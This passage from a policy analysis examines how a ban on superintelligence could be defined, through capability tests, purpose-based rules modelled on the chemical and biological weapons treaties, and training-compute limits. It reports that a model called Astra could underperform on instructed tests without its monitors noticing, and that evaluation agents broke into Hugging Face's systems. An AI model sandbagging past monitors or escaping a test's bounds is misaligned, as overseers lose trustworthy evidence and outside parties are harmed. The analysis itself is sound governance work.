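METR considered none of its three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it was an expert judgement based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

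A high score is stronger evidence about a model's capability than a low score. If a model completes a task honestly, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the evaluators may have used a poor harness, or the model may have held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted, but it does show that a low score isn't proof of safety, even with this kind of monitoring.

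### Cut-offs on a smooth curve

Even if evaluators solved all these problems and agreed on one trustworthy score, that score might rise smoothly as models improved. Any cut-off would then separate two systems that were practically identical. For example, Astra scored 59.3 per cent in the Standard harness at its second-highest reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent at its highest, so a limit of 60 per cent would fall between two settings of the same model.

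Perplexity shows the same difficulty more clearly. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. To calculate it, evaluators average the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, then take the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A ban on models with a perplexity below 5 would forbid one at 4.99 and permit one at 5.01.

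In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross them until they reached a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that the proposal did not specify the milestone or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". They want the limits to evolve as safety techniques and human capabilities improve.

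Pachocki acknowledges some of the weaknesses, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, and perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. The failure to capture gains from reasoning is the most serious weakness for a ban, since a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its legal status.

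Some abilities arrive abruptly. ARC Prize describes a "binary-like" pattern in which a frontier model, once it understands how a game works, generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If a threat depended on one such ability, the natural cut-off would be the point where that ability appears. But most routes to catastrophe need many abilities, and average progress across them looks smooth even if each one arrives suddenly.

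One reply is to leave a safety margin, so that a model just inside the limit is still harmless. The margin has to be at least as large as the measurement error, which was large for Sol. Suppose that danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for Sol is about 3.5 times its estimate of 11.3 hours, so a limit that allowed for this uncertainty would be about 11 hours. The dispute over cheating changes the estimate by a factor of about 24, and allowing for that would lower the limit to about 1 hour 40 minutes. This would forbid GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR considered low-risk and which has an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

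Graded bands make classification mistakes less serious. OpenAI treats models as "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity, with stronger safeguards for Critical ones, so a misclassified model gets somewhat too much protection or somewhat too little. This works well for reporting duties and security rules. A ban can use bands for everything below the prohibition, but its top boundary still determines whether a model is legal, so mistakes there remain serious.

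Smooth progress in AI is not, by itself, a good objection to a capability ban, because a cut-off can be useful without marking a real difference. People don't suddenly become fit to drive at seventeen, but a legal driving age is useful because everyone knows what it is, and any age within a few years would do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of AI thresholds, calling them "often imperfect but necessary tools".

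However, convention justifies the exact position of a threshold only while the scale keeps its meaning. A year of age will mean the same thing in a century, but ARC-AGI-3 has almost no room above 99.9 per cent, so it can't distinguish Astra from a far more capable successor. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number, which fits poorly with a ban that nobody expects to revise.

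### How OpenAI applied its own threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, had a written definition of Critical cyber capability before Astra existed. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
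- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Its results were only preliminary, but it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

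"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence about a model, so the model's status can change when evaluators learn more, even if the model stays the same. Its advantage as a legal test is that doubt counts against the developer. Read literally, though, it would cover nearly every capable model, because no finite series of tests can completely exclude an ability. OpenAI used the phrase only after Astra had performed strongly, so it must have had some idea of how much evidence makes a doubt serious, but the threshold's wording doesn't specify this.

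Several of the other words needed interpretation too. Besides the benchmarks, OpenAI relied on expert-led assessments in which Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The results are impressive, but two targets are not obviously "many", and a court might ask whether a browser is a "critical system". OpenAI also didn't specify in its announcement which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary resembles the condition about unknown flaws, but replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, used the same phrase with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A model that needs a hint at every tenth step would fit the summary but not the original condition.

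OpenAI may still have reached the right answer. It had good reason to read its threshold broadly, since the consequence was stronger safeguards and some delay, and it released Astra two days after the announcement. Under a permanent ban, the developer would lose the model, so it would contest the threshold's wording in detail, and an enforcer might hesitate to act on preliminary results.

The tests can be dangerous. Agents running a different OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so an enforcer that tests for attack skills also has to contain the tests. After that incident, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The Critical cyber conditions were the same on 1 September as on 7 August, but OpenAI can still redraft a threshold as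 a model approaches it, which makes it a poor template for a permanent enforcer.

### The four precursor skills

The draft by ControlAI names four precursor skills that ministers must put on their list. All four refer to what a system can do "independently":

- gain unauthorised access to computer systems;
- manipulate people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm;
- obtain enough money or credit to acquire infrastructure, staff or other resources;
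- design, produce, modify or procure technologies that pose a substantial risk to public safety or national security.

These definitions name kinds of ability without setting a minimum level. A simple program that tries common passwords can gain unauthorised access to a badly protected computer, and a modest automated shop could earn enough to rent a server. The fourth skill covers biological weapons but also vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which includes every car. Under the draft, having one of these skills is not in itself an offence.

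Under the draft, a system has a skill "independently" if it can exercise the skill without meaningful human control over the important steps. Human involvement doesn't amount to meaningful control if it is nominal or consists only of providing resources, access or labour at the system's direction. A system therefore still counts as independent if the developer employs someone to press "approve", or if a technician mixes chemicals on its instructions. The test is what the system *could* do, so even conscientious supervision doesn't change the result if the system could exercise the skill without it.

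The same wording doesn't cover a model that supplies the one step an expert weapon-maker is missing. If the expert directs the work, the model isn't acting independently, however many people the weapon kills. That limit is reasonable in a law about superintelligence, but a ban on means of mass killing would also need to cover assistance.

The draft sets its threshold at a "material" improvement, which triggers its presumption of risk. Work designed to produce such an improvement also counts as facilitating ASI. The draft defines "material" as an increase that an expert would find meaningful, but only for the section on precautions. The sections on the main offence also use the word, and a court would probably apply the same definition there.

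More seriously, the draft doesn't specify the starting point for the comparison. If a developer releases an update every month and each one raises a skill by 3 per cent, an expert might find no single update meaningful, yet the skill would double in two years. The test is also strictest on developers who are behind. A small company that raises its model's success rate at hacking from 5 to 20 per cent has made a material improvement by any ordinary reading, while a market leader that goes from 90 to 91 per cent may not have, even though its model is far more dangerous. Ministers could fix both problems by measuring every model against a baseline from a set date and adding an absolute ceiling, but the ceiling would need the kind of cut-off that the word "material" was meant to avoid.

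The draft defines "AI system" broadly enough to include the software around the model, so someone who triples a model's hacking score by changing two settings has arguably improved the system. On that reading, a customer could commit the offence through elicitation, without training anything.

ControlAI's draft deals better with contamination. Inspectors may test a system without the developer watching, and the developer may not keep the test's design or detailed results. Any conclusions that ministers publish must not reveal the methods. Dishonest developers then can't train their models to pass, but honest ones also can't check beforehand whether a model is legal.

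### Rice's theorem

Testing only samples a model's behaviour, and there is a limit to how far a mathematical check of the program could replace it. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has a given property. His theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program computes rather than how its code looks.

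The proof assumes a checker that can always determine whether a program will ever print a forbidden message. For any program P that does not itself print the message, we can write a new program that runs P and then prints it. The new program prints the message if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

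Any inspector that checks every possible program against a ban must therefore sometimes prohibit a harmless program, allow a harmful one or fail to decide.

The theorem still allows proofs about what particular programs do, and engineers regularly produce them. A law could permit only systems that come with such a proof. That would forbid many harmless systems whose makers couldn't find one, but the provably secure AI that Forethought hopes for remains possible.

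The number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle to testing today's models than Rice's theorem. A model that reads a limited amount of text and produces a limited answer has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle evaluators could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and evaluators can test only a minute fraction of them. They would also need a mathematical definition of the forbidden behaviour, which is hard to write for something like manipulation, because its success depends on the person the model is talking to.

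### The biology model under test

The hypothetical biology model "possibly" has a weapons skill, and each of the five choices affects whether a test would find it. Software tasks would reveal little about that skill, so the evaluators need biology tasks.

Whether evaluators find a forbidden capability could depend on how many copies of the system they test. Suppose that a single copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of completing a forbidden design task. Evaluators who tested only that copy would probably record that it lacked the skill. If a thousand copies made independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. This counts as an ability only if the system can recognise the successful design among the failures, so evaluators should test for that too.

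To meet ControlAI's idea of independence, the system would also have to succeed without meaningful human direction. The scientists who use it for vaccines may provide such direction by choosing its targets and reviewing its designs, so the evaluators would have to test it without them. Technicians who only carry out its plans could still take part.

If the full system completed the task under those conditions, a ban on AI that can design biological weapons would cover it, whatever the developer intended. If months of testing found no evidence of the skill, the system would be legal under a ban on models shown to have it, but a ban on models for which evaluators "cannot rule out" the skill would keep the system illegal until someone decided how much testing was enough.

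## Defining the ban by purpose when a skill has lawful uses

A test can show that an AI system has a dangerous skill, but not what anyone will use the skill for. People who defend a computer network and people who want to break into it both search its software for flaws, and often build a working attack to check that a flaw is real. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defenders repair the flaw and the attackers exploit it. In biology, a scientist who predicts how a virus could escape the immune system may be designing a vaccine that will still work next year, or a virus that defeats this year's vaccine.

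This is *dual-use continuity*, in which the lawful and harmful uses draw on the same skill and there is no gap between them where a drafter could draw the line. Banning AI that finds software flaws would take it from defenders as well as attackers, and permitting it would leave it available to both. Moving the cut-off doesn't help much, because a model that is worse at attack will usually be worse at defence too.

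Drafters can instead try to ban some steps of a cyberattack and allow others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, listed "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets among the dangerous abilities, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A narrower law might forbid only the exploitation. But a company with ten thousand known flaws and time to repair a hundred needs to know which ones an attacker could exploit, so even this law would hinder defenders somewhat.

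In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, whose weapons have a clearly dangerous purpose that distinguishes them from power stations. He argues that a more powerful AI system is directly a more dangerous one. Defining a ban by purpose tries to address this problem by keeping the skill itself legal but forbidding people to hold or use it for prohibited purposes. Chemical weapons law has worked this way since the 1990s.

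### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and no expiry date, which makes it one of the closest existing models for a permanent ban. It could not forbid all poisonous chemicals, because industry needs some that armies used as weapons in the First World War, including chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. A list of known weapons would not have been enough either, because chemists could invent new ones.

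Article II of the convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes, begins by covering almost everything. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. All such chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The article permits four kinds of purpose:

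- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that don't depend on using toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. The purpose must be permitted, and the types and quantities of the chemical must also be consistent with that purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this second requirement the "Principle of Consistency". The table applies both requirements to simple cases.

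| Case | Permitted purpose? | Type and quantity fit? | Chemical weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at a waterworks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chlorine released over a town to kill its residents | No | Irrelevant | Yes |
| Tear gas that police keep for riots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tear gas fired at enemy soldiers in battle | No | Irrelevant | Yes |
| A tonne of nerve agent in a laboratory that tests antidotes | Yes, according to the laboratory | No | Yes |

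The second requirement matters in the last case because an inspector who cannot verify a laboratory's intentions can still measure how much nerve agent it holds. A tonne is more than any programme of antidote tests needs.

The convention also lists the permitted purposes rather than the forbidden ones, so its drafters did not have to foresee every hostile use. Kelle (2022) writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the negotiators in the 1980s were thinking mainly of wars between states. The text never mentions terrorists, but a terrorist's nerve gas is a chemical weapon under it because terrorism is not a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are vague, however. A government could claim that it holds an incapacitating drug for law enforcement, for example, and somebody would have to decide how much a police force could plausibly need.

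### What the lists add

The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, Schedule 2 those with significant peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses widely. The schedules determine what members declare and what inspectors look for, but they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019). The treaty thus uses precise rules for inspection and a broad standard for the prohibition.

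The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that those governments did not propose listing them because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. The original schedules therefore omitted the Novichoks, but the criterion covered them from the start without naming them. This is an advantage because an exact definition can show readers what to build.

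In March 2018 someone used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. A few months later Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same kind of poison. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The attacker had used a chemical weapon, even though no schedule listed the poison.

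The members added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 by an amendment that took effect in June 2020. The amendment's descriptions covered an estimated 300 billion possible molecules even on a restricted count, according to Kelle. That August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok that was not on the list because it combined features of two of the newly listed groups, but the criterion again covered it.

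Listing a chemical still makes a practical difference. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members must declare facilities that work with Schedule 1 chemicals and admit inspectors, but need not declare any they have already dismantled. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. If Russia finished the demolition before the amendment took effect, it never had to declare the site. The criterion had forbidden Novichok weapons all along, but inspectors had no routine reason to look for them.

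The criterion also doesn't establish who broke the law. In 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally questioned Russia about the Navalny poisoning, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions. Kelle asks how an enforcer of the treaty is supposed to know that a chemical is intended as a weapon. A poisoning is good evidence of the purpose, but before one happens an enforcer has to infer the purpose from the stock, which gets harder as weapons become more potent. The convention exempts laboratories from declaration if they make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Milligrams of the most potent nerve agents can kill, and if a lethal dose is ten milligrams, 100 grams contains 10,000 lethal doses.

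### The biological version

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, has 189 members and is of unlimited duration, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article I, as reproduced by NTI, forbids states to develop, make or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example by vaccination.

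The two treaties use similar ideas but set different tests. Under the chemical treaty, an inspector considers what the holder intends and then checks whether the stock fits that purpose. For agents and toxins, the test under the biological treaty is whether such a stock has any peaceful justification. This test is easier to enforce because the inspector doesn't have to establish intent, and a government can't excuse an enormous store of anthrax by sincerely planning to use it peacefully. But a small sample is easy to justify whatever its holder intends, and microbes multiply, so a harmless quantity may become dangerous within days.

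Article I also applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". That wording predates the genetic engineering industry but still covers its products without an amendment. Both treaties have aged well in this respect because they describe what a substance does to living things and what it is for, regardless of how people make it.

### Applying the criterion to AI

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the chemical convention as a model for AI and claims that it works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. The Novichok cases support this claim about what the law covers, but the claim is weaker for enforcement. Much of the treaty's power before an attack comes from evidence about the types and quantities of chemicals, and AI provides little comparable evidence.

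A model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers set by training. If a hospital and a terrorist each have one copy of the weights, they have the same thing in the same amount. An inspector could instead count how many copies are running, or how much computation they use, but nobody knows how many copies a vaccine project should need. ControlAI's draft bill would begin to track this use by requiring designated suppliers of computing power to record who receives it, how much, and for what purpose, although they would have to record the purpose only "so far as is known to the provider". A customer who intends to break the law will presumably tell the supplier that the purpose is lawful.

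Chemicals can be divided by purpose. If a factory has 100 tonnes of chlorine and sends 90 to a waterworks, only the remaining ten can go into weapons. A model can't be divided like this because lawful use doesn't use it up. A single copy on a company's servers may help a million people with lawful work and also help one person with a poisoning. If only the company's purpose determines whether the model is legal, the poisoning doesn't affect its status, but if any user's purpose can make it illegal, almost every popular model would be banned.

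A purpose-based ban also has to deal with purposes that change. If a thief steals chlorine from a waterworks, the waterworks can measure how much is missing. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot know what the copies are used for or get them back. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to cryptography for related reasons. Both run on ordinary computers, consist of algorithms rather than objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. This comparison seems closer than the one with chemicals, and it offers less hope of controlling a model once it is public.

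Type can still reveal purpose when a system is specialised. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin built to train a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It is hard to think of a peaceful use for that skill. The chemical convention similarly covers munitions "specifically designed" to harm through toxicity. A purpose definition could therefore work fairly well for AI built as a weapon. It would be harder to apply to general systems, which nobody designed for any one purpose.

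Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of AI weaponization meant to cover both kinds. An AI system is weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to materially facilitate such effects. It is also weaponized if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do any of these things. The intention criterion is meant to distinguish a terrorist group from a researcher who studies toxicology. But they add that intention is hard to prove and not enough for prevention, so a system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponized whatever its developer intends.

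The word "or" undoes much of this distinction. If the toxicologist's model can design a new poison, it meets the capability half of the definition, whatever the toxicologist intends. Enforcers will usually rely on that half because capability is easier to prove than intention. The definition then works like a capability definition, with the dual-use problem that a purpose test was supposed to solve. Requiring both intention and capability would protect the toxicologist, but enforcers would again face the difficulty of proving intention.

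These difficulties all concern people who misuse AI. Uncontrollable AI is a deeper problem for a purpose definition, because there may be no bad purpose to find. Nerve gas has no aims of its own, so the treaty only has to cover the purposes of the people who hold it. But an autonomous system may do things that neither its developer nor its user intended. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company was running a cyber evaluation, which any sensible list of permitted purposes would include. A purpose definition can help ban means of mass killing, but it can't by itself ban AI that escapes control.

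### Good purpose as no defence

ControlAI's draft takes the opposite approach to the chemical convention. Under section 7(3), people charged with intentionally working towards ASI can't defend themselves by showing that their activities:

- were intended to produce benefits of any kind;
- followed voluntary codes or self-regulatory commitments meant to control the risk;
- were an adjunct to research for other purposes.

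The draft still requires intention, so purpose has not disappeared from it entirely. Criminal lawyers distinguish intention from motive. A man who robs a bank to pay for his daughter's operation still intends to rob the bank. His motive may reduce his sentence, but it doesn't make him innocent. Section 7(3) applies the same distinction to ASI. Prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to do the forbidden work, but the reason doesn't matter. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, the reason for holding a chemical can make holding it legal.

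Banning superintelligence regardless of its purpose is the right choice if one accepts the drafters' view of the danger. A system that escapes its makers' control would be just as dangerous if they had built it to cure cancer. Scher says that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill its makers along with everyone else. If so, the law could not safely allow anyone to have one, however responsible they were.

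The section is harder to defend in borderline cases, because deliberately improving a precursor skill counts as facilitating ASI. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into computers so that the company can warn their owners. The company has no interest in superintelligence, but prosecutors could charge it with the intentional offence, and section 7(3) would rule out its best argument. The company also could not rely on having followed a voluntary policy such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

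Section 7(3) does not apply to the reckless form of the offence. For that form, the court asks whether a reasonable person would have gone ahead, and it might well give weight to the expected benefits. A vaccine company whose model became better at designing weapons as a side effect could then cite the value of its vaccines in its defence, but one that deliberately improved the same skill, perhaps to test its safeguards, could not. Treating deliberate work more severely is reasonable, though the company that acted deliberately may have been the more careful of the two.

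### Licensing by user and purpose

A ban that makes no exception for good purposes also forbids people to use dangerous skills for protection. An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, raises this objection to a proposed treaty on superintelligence. It concedes that AI could help design deadly new viruses, but argues that the same AI could help develop vaccines against them, or even one universal vaccine. It questions whether fear of the viruses should lead us to give up the vaccines, and prefers a clear international statement that using AI to design such viruses is unacceptable.

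This is a good argument against banning every system with a dangerous biological skill, but it does not show that the benefits will outweigh the harm. Defence can be harder than attack even when both need the same skill. A vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach millions of people, while an attacker may need to release a virus only once. An international statement would not stop someone willing to commit mass murder. The argument is also weak against a ban on uncontrollable AI, since nobody could count on such a system to make the vaccine.

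One reply is that the law can license the skill to particular users for particular purposes, rather than forbid or permit it to everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous it covers. A state may make them for permitted purposes at a single small-scale facility if it describes the facility to the OPCW and declares its planned activities each year.

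AI companies have begun to restrict access too. Axios reported that OpenAI released Astra but limited access to its most powerful cyber tools, so two customers could use the same model and have different abilities. These limits work only while the weights stay on servers the company controls, so a licensing scheme has to forbid publishing the weights and protect them from theft.

Licensing could also provide some evidence of a user's purpose, which can't be inferred from a model's weights but may be inferred from a record of requests. If a company licensed to test its own network asks the model for attacks on a hospital's network, the target does not fit the declared purpose. An enforcer could apply a version of the Principle of Consistency to the targets and number of requests, much as the OPCW applies it to types and quantities of chemicals. This method would catch careless offenders more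 easily than patient ones, who could keep their requests close to those of a real defender. It would also require someone to read a lot of confidential work.

Governments can also sort users by country. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that gave trusted allies easier access to advanced chips and trained model weights, refused countries of concern, and set quotas for most others. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework. In December the government allowed sales of powerful chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could reverse course so easily because they had never defined the weaponization that the controls were meant to prevent, so there was no agreed evidence they had to address first. Commercial and diplomatic interests shaped the decisions instead. A permanent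 ban with licences would always face the same pressure, because every licence is valuable to somebody. Its text would need to specify who may hold a licence, for what purposes, and what evidence should end it.

### The biology model by purpose

Under a definition modelled on the chemical convention, the hypothetical biology model would probably be legal if its developer built it for vaccine work. The laboratory-planning tools fit that purpose. The thousand copies are harder to judge because there is no accepted number of copies for a vaccine project, so an enforcer would have to find out what they were doing. If a user had half of them working on a weapon, that use would be illegal, but the developer might not have broken the law.

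Under ControlAI's draft, the developer could ask the court to consider the value of the vaccines only if the model's weapons skill had improved as a side effect of the vaccine work.

A licensing scheme would let the developer offer the model's riskier functions to approved vaccine laboratories, keep the weights on its servers, and check whether requests matched each laboratory's declared work. If the developer published the weights instead, its purpose would still be to help people make vaccines, but an enforcer would have to establish the purpose of everyone who had downloaded a copy.

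## Limits on training computation and bans on research

A limit on training computation can apply before a model is trained, because developers know in advance roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will take. A capability test needs a finished model, and a purpose test needs someone who holds or uses one. Counting operations also doesn't require judging what the model could do or what anyone wants it for. But the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling, which pushes drafters who rely on such a limit towards banning research as well.

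### Counting operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. It then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the correction. This gives a rule of thumb for common language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

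One of the European Commission's examples for the EU's AI Act is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Estimating training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

An inspector who distrusts a developer's figures can instead estimate the computation from the hours its chips ran. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, which came to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, but chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours therefore could not tell whether this run had stayed below a limit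 of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The unit used to measure training computation can go out of date. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but faster to process, and a literal reading of that definition would count none of those operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's count.

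Scher and his co-authors, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prefer to limit what models can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and once it is trained, it may be too late to contain it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that computation correlates reasonably well with capability and cost, and that outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips.

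*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own training computation. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough for enforcement. Training computation can be counted in principle, but for now an enforcer would need inspectors on site to verify it.

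### MIRI's limits and the reasons for them

The MIRI team's agreement, published in November 2025, has the same three limits as the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website: 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training, and 10²² as the threshold for approval and monitoring. Under the MIRI team's agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing, at the training site, before it starts. The website's treaty is less strict, because thirty days of silence can count as consent.

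People may keep using models that already exist, including those above the limit. The agency can also grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, and exempted work may exceed 10²⁴.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, when it is sensible to brake hard. It therefore set the main limit below the computation used to train models that seemed safe in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

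By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them have public weights that no enforcer could recall. An enforcer could still stop people from modifying these models heavily, which is why post-training has its own, lower limit. The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is about a week's work for 16 H100s running at full speed. Those chips cost around $500,000, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

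Sixteen H100s are also the most that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities. Reaching 10²⁴ operations on them would take two years at full speed, or about four at the speed in the Commission's example. MIRI hopes that somebody would notice a training run that long.

MIRI admits that its main limit is a gamble. A commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of that limit, might be enough for a superintelligence. He gave no argument for this, but MIRI's reasoning can't rule it out, since that reasoning is based on how existing models have behaved and not on any theory of what superintelligence requires.

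### Legal thresholds in Europe and California

The thresholds already in force trigger duties and don't prohibit anything. The table puts them beside MIRI's.

| Training FLOP | Text | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's agreement | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose and brings basic duties |
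| 10²³ | MIRI's agreement | Prohibition, for post-training |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's agreement | Prohibition, for any training run |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with further duties |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | The model counts as a "frontier model", with duties for its developer |

Another reader of MIRI's post compared its figure with the EU's and California's, and warned that governments would find 10²⁴ hard to accept when California doesn't treat a model as frontier until its training has used a hundred times as much computation. He suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility, not safety. He may be right, but there is no reason to expect a threshold for paperwork to match one for prohibition, because they serve different purposes.

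The European thresholds are not strict cutoffs. Developers can contest the presumption at 10²⁵, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the 10²³ criterion isn't an absolute rule, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that models specialised for tasks such as weather forecasting fall outside the definition of general-purpose AI even above that threshold. The Commission first proposed 10²² for this criterion, then raised it tenfold within months, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A tenfold change is tolerable when a mistake means some documentation for a developer, but in a ban it could decide whether a company may exist.

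The EU and MIRI also treat modified models differently. Under the EU's rules, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 300 times MIRI's limit for post-training. MIRI's fixed limit is better for a ban, because a relative limit permits the largest modifications to the most powerful models.

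Reformers also want to move the two kinds of threshold in opposite directions. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months and a fixed threshold covers more and more of them. Miotti's draft treaty provides for yearly reviews, which are expected to lower its limits. Both changes make sense because the EU wants to single out the most advanced models of the day, while a ban has to keep out a fixed level of danger that takes less and less computation to reach.

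### How quickly a limit wears out

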